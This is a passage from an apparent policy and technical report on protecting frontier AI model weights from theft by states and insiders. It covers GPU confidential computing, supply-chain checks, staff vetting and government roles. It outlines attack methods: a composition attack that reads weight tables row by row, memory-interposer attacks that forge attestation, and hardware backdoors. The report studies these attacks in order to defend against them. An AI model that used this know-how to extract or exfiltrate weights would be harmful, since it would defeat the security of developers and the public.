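Checking signatures also offers limited protection, because approved programs can leak the weights. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a table of weights. If the host can run that one operation on an input of its choice, it can send a 1 followed by zeros and get back one row of the table. By repeating this with the 1 in each position, it can copy the whole table without running any unapproved code. Thiergart and colleagues call combining permitted operations to extract data a composition attack, and they say that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

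### What current chips offer

NVIDIA's Blackwell chips already have commercial versions of several of these features. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes their confidential mode. The GPU encrypts its links to the host processor and to other GPUs, and releases session keys only after attestation passes.

Thiergart and colleagues identify two further gaps. First, Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment inside the host processor, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, which shields one virtual machine from the rest of the host. *C8s* (2026), a design for running cloud software in such environments, confirms that the GPU's confidential mode works only with a processor that provides one. An attacker who breaks the processor's protection can therefore also undermine the GPU's. Second, chip makers exclude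 physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist.

Published accounts differ on whether the weights are encrypted in the GPU's own memory. *C8s* says they are. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says the GPU only controls who may read its memory, because decrypting the weights for every calculation would be too slow. The *CloakLM* account is probably right, since it is more detailed and gives a technical reason, but outsiders can't easily check it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, found NVIDIA's system proprietary and hard to inspect, and had to piece together how it works before they could test it. If the weights are unencrypted in memory, someone who can probe a running GPU can read them directly.

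NVIDIA announced a newer generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026. VentureBeat reports that Vera Rubin encrypts every link among the 72 GPUs and 36 host processors in a rack, and NVIDIA calls it the first protected environment to cover a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has entered production and lists 11 cloud providers adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing.

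Rubin protects more links than Blackwell, but it apparently still depends on the host processor. In a briefing reported in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, NVIDIA said the Vera processor's confidential computing feature makes the rack-wide environment possible. NVIDIA designs Vera itself, so a customer must trust one maker instead of two.

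A training site with 100,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 of these racks, and Jain and colleagues note that the protected environment does not extend to the networks between them. NVIDIA sells separate network encryption that runs at up to 800 gigabits a second and could cover some of that traffic.

| Feature in the SL5 standard | Blackwell | Vera Rubin, as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Yes, together with the host processor's | Yes |
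| Encrypted links between accelerators | Within one multi-GPU system | Across a rack of 72 GPUs |
| Memory isolation controlled by the accelerator | No | Apparently not |
| Code checks that don't rely on the host processor | No | Unclear |
| Defence against composition attacks | No | Unclear |
| Protection against physical attack | Outside the threat model | Unclear |

Companies have also avoided confidential computing because it slows models down. Jain and colleagues cite measurements showing that it adds 10 to 20 percent to response times, and say that most models in service run without it. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA promises that Vera Rubin will run nearly as fast with protection as without it. If that proves true in ordinary use, companies will have less reason to leave confidential computing off.

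### Attacks by someone with access to the server

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the protected environments in server processors, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. The chips' designs had not accounted for physical attacks. Each attack used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The Hacker News (2025) reported that TEE.fail was the first to work on DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

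In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest operator has.

The weak point was the processor's memory encryption, which always turns the same data at the same address into the same encrypted text. Someone who watches the memory traffic can learn from the repetitions. On a fully updated machine, the team recovered a key that Intel's attestation depends on, and could then forge proofs that a machine was protected. They also ran AI programs on a GPU without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check, because that check relies on the processor's attestation.

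Intel (2025) replied that its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks of this type. AMD took the same position, and SC Media reported that neither company planned a fix. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, argues that the attacks confirm the makers were right to exclude physical access. That is a fair answer to a cloud customer who trusts the people running the data centre, but it doesn't help a company whose attackers may include one of its own technicians.

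The attacks are also the best evidence that these features must be built in before tapeout. Intel's earlier protected environment for personal computers changed the encryption every time it wrote to memory, which would have defeated this method. Intel dropped this from its server chips to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. It has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a real fix requires changing the hardware.

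Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which went on sale in 2021. The chip derives its attestation key from this secret, so an attacker who has it could sign false statements about which software the machine is running.

An SL5 site would be much harder to attack with an interposer than the servers in these studies. Its rules forbid anyone to be alone near the machines, so a technician would need an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. However, a state could add the device before delivery, or it could buy a server of the same type, extract the key in its own laboratory and use it to make an unprotected machine look genuine. If the attacker can also connect that machine to the network of a company that accepts any genuine chip, the company might send it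 the weights.

As a remedy, Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers list the individual processors they know to be in a secure place and accept only those. A company that owns its servers could easily make this list as it installs them. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes something similar for rented machines. Ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is, so the design adds a second proof that the machine belongs to a known cloud provider. Neither method stops an attacker who tampers with a machine on the list.

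### How long a new chip takes

Few chip makers publish their full development schedules, but some public dates give a rough idea of how long a chip takes. Google designed, built and installed its first AI chip, the TPU, in 15 months, which was unusually fast. That chip only ran trained models and was far simpler than a modern accelerator. OpenAI and Broadcom said in October 2025 that they had been working together on a chip for 18 months and planned to begin installing it in the second half of 2026, which would be 27 to 32 months after they started.

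Features that nobody has built before take longer. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance strong enough to stop a state takes 18 months to four years to develop, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of the field's most urgent security projects. The table shows when each kind of work would finish if it started in October 2026. The last row assumes that a chip with the new tamper protection takes another year to manufacture, test and install.

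| Work | Time needed | Finished |
|---|---|---|
| A simple chip at the speed of Google's first TPU | 15 months | January 2028 |
| A custom chip at OpenAI and Broadcom's planned speed | 27 to 32 months | January to June 2029 |
| Tamper resistance against states | 18 months to 4 years | April 2028 to October 2030 |
| The same, in installed chips | 2.5 to 5 years | April 2029 to October 2031 |

A custom chip could barely meet the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Tamper protection could meet it only if its development went about as fast as the most optimistic firms expect.

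A company that buys from NVIDIA also has to fit its requests to NVIDIA's schedule. New architectures have arrived about every two years, and NVIDIA's roadmap puts the one after Rubin, called Feynman, in 2028. NVIDIA may already have settled much of that design. A feature left out of Feynman would probably have to wait until around 2030, unless NVIDIA can add it in firmware. NVIDIA has also improved its confidential computing gradually, announcing the first of three generations in March 2022 and reaching a protected rack almost four years later.

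### If the features come late

A company whose chips lack these features has four main alternatives. Two use software on existing chips, and the other two need a chip maker's help.

One software method prevents composition attacks by giving the host fewer operations to combine. The programs that run on an accelerator are called kernels, and the host normally runs a long series of small ones. A company can fuse them into a few larger kernels that each do a whole stage of the work, then verify that no kernel or sequence of kernels reveals the weights. This makes the company's software more complicated. The method also needs a check that stops the host from loading a different kernel, and on Blackwell that check depends on the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether the approach is practical for training, fine-tuning or studying a model's internal workings. It looks most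 promising for finished models, whose software seldom changes.

CloakLM, the other software method, makes stolen memory harder to use. Programs that run models usually store the weights in large, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies a GPU's memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM scatters the weights across memory in 2-megabyte pieces, loads the model's layers in random order, and fills the link between host and GPU with harmless traffic to slow down copying. Jain and colleagues tested it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters.

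| Test | Normal software | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in orderly blocks (8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1) | 91% | 2% |
| Largest model rebuilt from copied memory in about eight hours | 11 GB | Under 64 MB |
| Time to copy 48 GB from a GPU | 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |
| Accuracy of a small image classifier rebuilt from recorded traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |

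CloakLM did not measurably slow the models once they were running. The results show that it defeats two known attacks, but they are little evidence of how well it would resist a state. In the memory test, the attacker tried different orders for the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. A state with months to work could look for better methods, such as matching pieces by the statistical patterns in their numbers. The traffic test used simulated recordings and a much simpler model than a chatbot.

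CloakLM also relies on the host, which keeps the record of where each piece is. The SL5 standard assumes that an attacker may control the host, and such an attacker could read the record. Jain and colleagues exclude this case and aim only to make theft harder. CloakLM is therefore most useful against someone who can reach the GPU's memory but not the host, and a company could use it alongside confidential computing.

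Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's AI chips, would solve more of the problem because the user doesn't have to trust the host processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, which would block many composition attacks. The design is good evidence that an accelerator doesn't have to depend on the host as Blackwell does. But American developers would need NVIDIA or another supplier to build something similar, and memory isolation would not stop someone from physically probing the chip.

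The most ambitious alternative is a secure weight module, which Gekker and colleagues describe as a tamper-resistant device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, such as a request for an answer. The weights would be stored in memory that can be written only once, and fixed connections would keep them from leaking into the area that handles requests and answers. The device would be much simpler than a GPU, so engineers might be able to prove mathematically that it cannot release the weights.

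Companies already use tamper-resistant modules to protect encryption keys, but the chips inside them are far less powerful than AI accelerators. Gekker and colleagues think a complete secure weight module is probably several years from production. They suggest it should lose less than 10 percent of a normal accelerator's performance, but nobody has shown this is possible. A thief could still distil the model from its answers. The module's write-once storage also can't hold weights that change during training, so it would protect only finished models, and weights in training would need other defences.

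More than 20 leaders from industry, government and research ranked possible projects for the same study. They ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and secure weight modules eighth, but put neither among the ten most cost-effective. The group was small, but its rankings suggest that even people who consider this hardware important expect it to be expensive for what it delivers.

### Checking suppliers and deliveries

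Every security feature inside a chip depends on nobody having altered the chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change it during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses all the other protections. States have also altered equipment on its way to the customer, so the standard covers suppliers, delivery and later use.

A company at SL5 would keep a list of its suppliers, ranked by how much damage each could do, and assess all of them continuously against the same criteria. It would examine companies four or five steps down the supply chain and require its direct suppliers to impose the same controls on their own suppliers. It would also have developers of critical hardware screened. If it couldn't trust any available version of a critical part, it would develop its own and keep everything needed to maintain it.

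Before accepting a delivery, the company would test a sample of the accelerators to check whether the host can read protected memory, whether attestation works, and whether the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Inspectors would also examine critical parts with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests before first use and at intervals afterwards.

Inspecting a random sample of chips can reveal widespread problems but is likely to miss a few altered chips. If 1 percent of 100,000 accelerators are fake, a random sample of 1,000 is almost certain to include at least one. But a state might need to alter far fewer. A trillion-parameter model fills the memory of about 25 chips, so 25 altered chips running the same copy could in principle access all the weights. Even if inspectors recognize every altered chip they examine, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22 percent chance (1 − 0.99^25) of catching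 any of those 25. The state would have trouble getting all 25 into the group that runs one copy, though it could also use fewer and wait for the company to move the model between chips.

A backdoor in the design would be present in every chip the inspectors sampled, but they might not recognise it. In 2013, a group led by Georg Becker showed that an attacker could weaken a chip's random number generator by changing only the electrical properties of some transistors. The altered chip would look normal under a microscope and pass its standard tests. Inspection is therefore better at finding added parts, such as an interposer, than changes inside the silicon.

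Counterfeits are a more ordinary risk. In 2024, a US court sentenced a Florida businessman for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which reached US military systems. The standard recommends buying only from approved sellers and manufacturers. Attestation also helps, because a fake chip doesn't have a key that the real maker has certified. That check fails if the counterfeiter has extracted a key from a genuine chip, as researchers did with Intel and AMD processors. The cheaper parts around the accelerator, such as cables and power supplies, often have no such key. A government foundry programme could supply some trusted parts, but private companies need a government contract to use it.

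### Dependence on a few makers

Under the standard, critical parts should come from more than one supplier where feasible, but for accelerators it often isn't. Jain and colleagues put NVIDIA's share of the accelerator market at about 92 percent, though the article they cite is about GPUs and so may leave out chips such as Google's TPUs. There are also few suppliers further up the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most advanced AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory they use.

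A second supplier also does less for secrecy with accelerators than with encryptors. Two encryptors can be placed in series so that the second makes up for a flaw in the first, but accelerators can't be combined this way because each one has to decrypt the weights it works on. If a company runs copies of a model on chips from two makers, a backdoor in either kind could expose the weights. The second supplier mainly protects against shortages and gives the company more bargaining power.

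Companies that design their own chips are in a stronger position because they can decide for themselves to add a security feature and pay for it. Google has its TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and OpenAI is working with Broadcom. Anthropic uses chips from Google, Amazon, and NVIDIA, and could ask all three for the same feature.

Gekker and colleagues report that businesses and governments increasingly ask for proof that an AI provider cannot read their data, which gives chip makers a commercial reason to improve encryption and attestation. Few of those customers need a chip that can resist attacks in a state's laboratory or protect its secrets from its own host processor. An AI company with limited influence over its suppliers should probably use that influence to ask for these two features, since the market is least likely to provide them otherwise.

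## Staff vetting and the role of governments

A chip can hide the weights from the machine around it, but people still have to install the chip, approve the code and hold the keys. A company can test a chip it distrusts or ask for a better one, but it has much less power to find out whether an employee works for a foreign state. Staff vetting is therefore the hardest part of SL5 for companies to achieve alone.

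### Two proven thefts

In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Ding's job gave him access to designs for Google's AI supercomputers, including details of its chips and the software that coordinates them. From May 2022, he copied text from internal files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He took more than 1,000 files over about a year. Meanwhile, he secretly became involved with one Chinese technology company and founded another. A colleague scanned his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Google discovered the uploads at the end of December 2023, 19 months after they began and after he had resigned.

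An earlier case had a commercial motive. Anthony Levandowski, a leading engineer in Google's self-driving car project, downloaded thousands of files before he left in 2016 to start a company that Uber bought. He pleaded guilty in 2020 to stealing one document, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving his sentence.

Neither man took the weights of a language model, and Ding's method would have been useless for moving terabytes. A background check at hiring would probably have missed him, because Google hired him in 2019 and prosecutors said his dealings with the Chinese companies began in 2022.

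### Five sensitivity levels

The SL5 standard assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the position is to the weights and critical infrastructure. SenL-1 is for basic employee access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. Thiergart and colleagues describe the system as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances.

| Level | Checks | Obligations |
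|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background form, periodic criminal checks, audits of accounts | Confidentiality agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references | Giving notice of travel, accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems | Special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

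Everyone fills in the form, which the standard calls a "Private SF-86" after the US government's questionnaire for security clearances. According to a RAND guide for applicants, the government's vetting covers subjects such as foreign contacts, dual citizenship, money, drug use, mental health and police records. A company can ask about some of the same subjects, but it can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. Lying on the government's form is also a federal crime, while someone who lies to an employer usually risks only their job.

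The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and more often at each higher level, down to every 13 months at SenL-5. Ding copied files for about 12 months. If screening dates are unrelated to the theft, the chance that a screening falls within a 12-month theft is 67 percent on an 18-month cycle and 92 percent on a 13-month cycle. The screening would still have to find something. The rules on second jobs, foreign contacts and travel might have been more effective against Ding, since he would have had to break several of them for months.

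Screening also works poorly when spies are rare. Suppose a company screens 1,000 people, two of whom work for a foreign state, and its checks catch 80 percent of spies but wrongly flag 5 percent of everyone else. On average, the checks flag 1.6 spies and 50 innocent people, so about 3 percent of those flagged are spies. The chance that at least one of the two spies gets through is 36 percent. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones, because a spy who passes looks like an honest employee. Governments have the same problem. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was spying for Moscow.

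Thiergart and colleagues rely on two-person rules partly to make up for weak vetting. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. The company can enforce two-person approval mathematically by splitting a decryption key. In a simple version, it adds a large random number to the key, gives the random number to one person and the total to the other, and deletes the original key. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their number alone. Rotating the pairs also makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together.

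The rule for entering red zones, the sealed rooms that hold SL5 systems, may be harder to follow. Only people with SenL-5, the highest level, may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present. Every office on the SL5 network is a red zone, so a researcher who works there needs either SenL-5 or a constant escort. If 500 researchers use the network, the company must either give most of them a level designed for a few custodians or employ a very large number of escorts. Giving SenL-5 to hundreds of people also makes it easier for a spy to get.

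### What an employer can't check

Several American employment laws limit what a company could do under the standard. These laws protect ordinary workers from intrusive employers, and most make no exception for people who guard model weights.

| Law | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| California's law on investigative consumer reports (ICRAA) | Secret background checks by outside investigators |
| Federal polygraph law | Lie detector tests for most private job applicants and employees |
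| Federal disability law | Medical questions before a job offer, and many afterwards |
| Federal immigration law | Rejecting people because of their citizenship or national origin |
| California's privacy law | Collecting data on staff without telling them, or refusing to show it to them |
| Illinois's biometric privacy law | Taking fingerprints or face scans without written consent |
| California's ban on non-compete agreements | Stopping a former employee from joining a rival |

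California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) matters most because most frontier companies have their headquarters in the state. It requires an employer that hires an investigator to tell the candidate what the inquiry covers, get written permission and let the candidate ask for a copy of the report. These rules protect people from false accusations, but they also show a spy what the company has found. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that the rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence at all, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026).

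California generally bans non-compete agreements, so a company there can forbid a former custodian to reveal secrets but not to work for a competitor. Thiergart and colleagues list monitoring in California and Illinois among their open questions.

A government could remove some of these obstacles without investigating anyone itself. Federal immigration law, for example, lets an employer require citizenship when a law, regulation or government contract demands it. Nevo points to nuclear power as a precedent for special employment rules. Federal rules require the private owners of nuclear plants to investigate people who need unescorted access, and the FBI checks those people's fingerprints. A similar rule for weight custodians would give AI companies access to records they cannot get now.

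### Foreign staff

Strict nationality rules would exclude many of the people who build the models. Just Security cites an estimate that, in July 2023, about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. Many of them may now be American citizens, so a citizenship rule would probably exclude a smaller share.

The government could impose such a rule suddenly, as it showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its foreign employees' access to them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

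That order extended an old principle of US export rules, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California counts as exporting it to that person's country. Companies in other industries manage this with a technology control plan, which sets out who may see which technology and how the company screens those people. Just Security recommends that AI companies use such plans but adapt them to record what staff ask the model and what it answers. A chip maker can record who opens a controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information on request.

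Under this proposal, most employees would need only a basic check against official lists. People who query unreleased models or test them for weapons knowledge would face questions about their travel, business ties and continuing contacts abroad. The few who could move raw weights would go through vetting close to that for a government clearance. Some Chinese citizens would still need individual licences, and companies might have to keep them away from tests that try to draw out weapons information.

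This approach treats a person's contacts as better evidence than a passport, which seems right for spies who are paid or persuaded. It works less well against coercion, because a state can threaten the family of an employee who has no suspicious contacts and no wish to help. An employee with relatives in such a state may need protection more than suspicion, and Nevo wants staff to have clear ways to tell the government about threats they receive.

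The choice between private vetting and government clearances is hardest when employees are not US citizens. The US government normally gives full clearances only to citizens, so a company that relied on them would lose some of its best researchers or have to keep them away from its best model. Private vetting is open to everyone but is weakest when the important records are abroad. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen non-citizens to the same standard as citizens.

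### What only a state can supply

Vetting is one of several services for which companies have only weaker substitutes.

| Government service | What it adds | Closest private substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Security clearances | Intelligence and police records, and legal penalties for lying | Background forms and interviews |
| Threat intelligence | Secret knowledge of which companies and suppliers a state is targeting | Security firms and sharing between companies |
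| NSA-certified encryptors | Designs that the agency has tested for protecting secrets | Two commercial encryptors in series |
| Trusted foundries | Chips from factories that the government has vetted | Inspection and approved sellers |
| State-level attack tests | Unpublished exploits and professional spies | Commercial testers |

A second commercial encryptor may be good enough, but companies can't buy a substitute for a government's threat intelligence. For example, an agency might learn from an intercepted message that a state has recruited a company's technician, which the company couldn't discover by improving its own logs. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (2020), an association of intelligence agencies' staff and contractors, argued that companies need more of the government's information about possible insider threats. It wanted changes to the laws on sharing this information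 that would still respect employees' privacy and right to a fair process.

Attack tests are the only way to learn whether an SL5 site works before an enemy attacks it. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, break-ins, deception and the logins of real employees. The companies would have to fix serious weaknesses quickly. Even these tests might be weaker than a top-priority operation, because an agency may save its best exploits for foreign targets. The CIA's part would also need careful legal review, since US law bars the agency from any internal security role.

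The American government has offered some of this help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies by 3 October. Under the memorandum, these partnerships "may" include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting, and better security at data centres, so each agency is free to offer much less. The memorandum also creates no legal right to any of this help.

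The SL5 Task Force now treats government help as one of two routes to vetting staff. *Personnel Screening*, a later version of the standard's vetting rule, describes a formal partnership that uses government investigators. This route gives the strongest assurance but may need new legislation. The other route is the private SenL system, which a company can use alone, although government information would help greatly. The Task Force calls vetting at the highest levels an active area of research. A company that wants to be ready by 2028 would be unwise to count on a law Congress has not passed, so it has to build the private system in any case.

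### Why companies may spend too little

Governments usually step in when they think the market will produce too little of something. The argument for doing so for AI security is that a theft would harm people other than the developer, and that a company that pays for security may fall behind rivals that don't.

In 2002 the economists Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under common assumptions about how spending reduces risk, an organisation should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss on security. The earlier example assumed a 52 percent chance of a theft over three years and $1 trillion of harm, a tenth of it borne by the developer. The developer's expected loss is therefore $52 billion, which justifies spending up to about $19 billion. Including the harm to others raises the expected loss to $520 billion, which justifies up to about $190 billion. A $30 billion programme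 would exceed the first limit but not the second.

The result depends on how much of the harm falls on the developer. If it bore a fifth instead of a tenth, its spending limit would rise to about $38 billion and it might pay for the programme itself. A company whose whole value depends on one model could easily suffer that large a share of the harm.

Competition adds to the problem. If SL5 slows one company's research by 5 percent, that company loses about 18 days a year to its rivals. A rule that slows all American companies equally would remove this disadvantage among them, but they may still lose ground to developers in countries without such a rule.

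*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), also gives reasons to doubt that AI companies neglect security in general. They have valuable property to protect, reputations to lose, and plenty of money and expertise. Several have promised more security than any law required, and Anthropic began work on its current protections before its own policy called for them.

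The companies' plans fit better with the idea that they stop short of what a state-level threat requires. Nevo found that Google DeepMind's 2025 plan called for only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI committed to no specific level for models that raised the risk of chemical or biological terrorism. Anthropic recommends SL4 for some models but says it can't commit to that level alone, which is almost exactly what we would expect from the argument about rivals.

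But a company that spends little on security isn't necessarily underinvesting. It might have concluded that a theft would do little harm, or that SL5 would fail anyway, and either belief would justify spending less even if the company had no rivals. We can conclude from the economic argument only that a company's choice is poor evidence of what the public needs.

### RAND's four models and Nevo's programme

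Mitch and colleagues studied security rules in other American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity and health care, and interviewed 17 people. They then described four ways to govern the security of frontier AI.

| Model | Who must comply | Strongest sanction | Expected security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government standards | All developers of high-risk models | Fines and suspension of operations | High | High |
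| Approval for government use | Developers that sell to federal agencies | Loss of approval | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Developers that join | Loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | None | Low | Low |

Only government standards would aim to protect model weights against state attackers. They would require Congress to pass a law. A new institute in the Commerce Department would inspect companies and receive quarterly risk reports, and government testers would try to break in. Approval for government use could start sooner, through purchasing rules, but a company that found the rules too strict could stop selling to the government. NSPM-11 comes closest to the fourth model.

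The ratings are expert judgements. Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to say which of the existing regimes produces the best security, and they spoke to few current employees of AI companies. Their examples still show how each kind of regime can fail. For example, American electricity companies ran a system of voluntary standards for decades, and some did not fully follow them. Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after a huge blackout.

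Making security rules legally binding was not enough in other industries. The office that enforces American health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while the number of incidents rose. Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and the law behind the chemical security programme expired in 2023. AI companies change their systems every few months, so an understaffed regulator could soon be enforcing outdated protections.

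RAND's first three models set goals for companies to meet, while Nevo's programme would have the government develop and pay for many of the tools. The White House would coordinate the programme. The Commerce Department would map the supply chain down to single components and shipping routes, and might keep a reserve of critical parts, as the government does with oil. Agencies would release some of their secret tamper-protection technology. The government would own the full-scale sites, which would cost tens of billions of dollars, and run them in partnership with companies, like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

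The two approaches could complement each other. No company could comply with a law that required SL5 today, and companies might not use optional tools because the first to adopt them would slow down. Taxpayer funding for the buildings also weakens the incentive to economise, because companies have less reason to object to expensive requirements and contractors have more reason to suggest them.

### What the law requires now

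None of the main laws on frontier AI requires SL5, and they leave most of the detail to companies. The strictest, the European Union's AI Act, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for each model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

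Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any others it expects. The code also calls for background checks on staff who could read or change unreleased weights. An earlier draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but under the final text each company sets its own goal. A developer could reasonably conclude that it should expect attacks from states, though the code does not require SL4 or SL5.

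California's frontier law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign state could steal a company's best model without triggering this reporting duty. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while by the earlier estimate, delaying a one-gigawatt data centre by six months costs about $2.5 billion.

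New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A developer can probably meet several of these laws with a single framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) combines elements of the European code and the California law, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with either.

The US government has relied on cooperation. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for technical standards for high-security military and intelligence data centres, and for agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. An executive order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks developers to share certain new models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. ExecutiveGov reports that the order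 rejects mandatory licences and approval before release. NSPM-11, issued three days later, asked for a plan for advanced, high-security government computing facilities, which could be the first to use SL5 designs.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, describes the two June directives as a move to a more "custodial" stance. That description fits the government's wish to see models early, but it applies less well to weight security, where a company can still decline every offer of help.

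### Objections to state involvement

Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees see the security rules for American defence contractors as a barrier to entering the market. Those firms often have no security staff, and they pay for audits, training and upgrades long after the initial work. If AI security rules also discouraged small firms, they would protect the largest developers from competition.

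The objection is weak against a rule limited to SL5, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a model that a state would make a top-priority target. It is stronger against a rule requiring SL3, which more developers may need. A regulator can reduce the problem by setting requirements according to risk. RAND's model for government standards does this, using the computing power used in training as its measure of risk. That measure will go out of date if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power.

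A government has to keep some things secret, such as the flaws it finds and the names of suspected spies, but it may also withhold information that the public needs. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI* objects that the White House intends to withhold the framework for reviewing models before release. The review process ran for its first eight weeks without published criteria or clear deadlines. The same could happen with weight security, where companies already redact much of what they report. The government could publish the requirements, the number of tests and the share of serious flaws that companies fixed on time, since this information would be of little help to an attacker.

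Secret vetting also harms individuals. Just Security suggests that the government keep sensitive intelligence to itself and give the company only a recommendation about access. This solves the problem with California's disclosure rules, but an employee who lost a job because of a mistake in a secret file would have no way to correct it. With the invented rates used earlier, 97 percent of the people flagged would be innocent. An independent body with access to the file could hear appeals, but then more people would know the secrets.

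The most serious objection is that a government that protects a model can also control it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling, restricting or altering, without the government's approval, any AI system the military depends on. Agencies must also end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* reads this as a requirement to drop companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their technology.

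A company that depends on the state for clearances would be in a weak position in such a dispute, because it could lose the ability to operate its own model if officials withdrew the clearances of its ten weight custodians. Refusing help with security does not keep a company free of state control, however. The June order against Anthropic shows that the government can stop access to a model even if the company doesn't rely on it for clearances.

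Companies and governments could limit the danger by keeping the services separate. An agency can warn a company about a spy without holding a copy of the weights, and its testers can attack a site that contains a dummy model of the same size. A company could also keep its own vetting system alongside government clearances, so that a political dispute would not leave it without custodians. Separation would be harder at the government-owned sites Nevo proposes, because the state would help decide who may enter.
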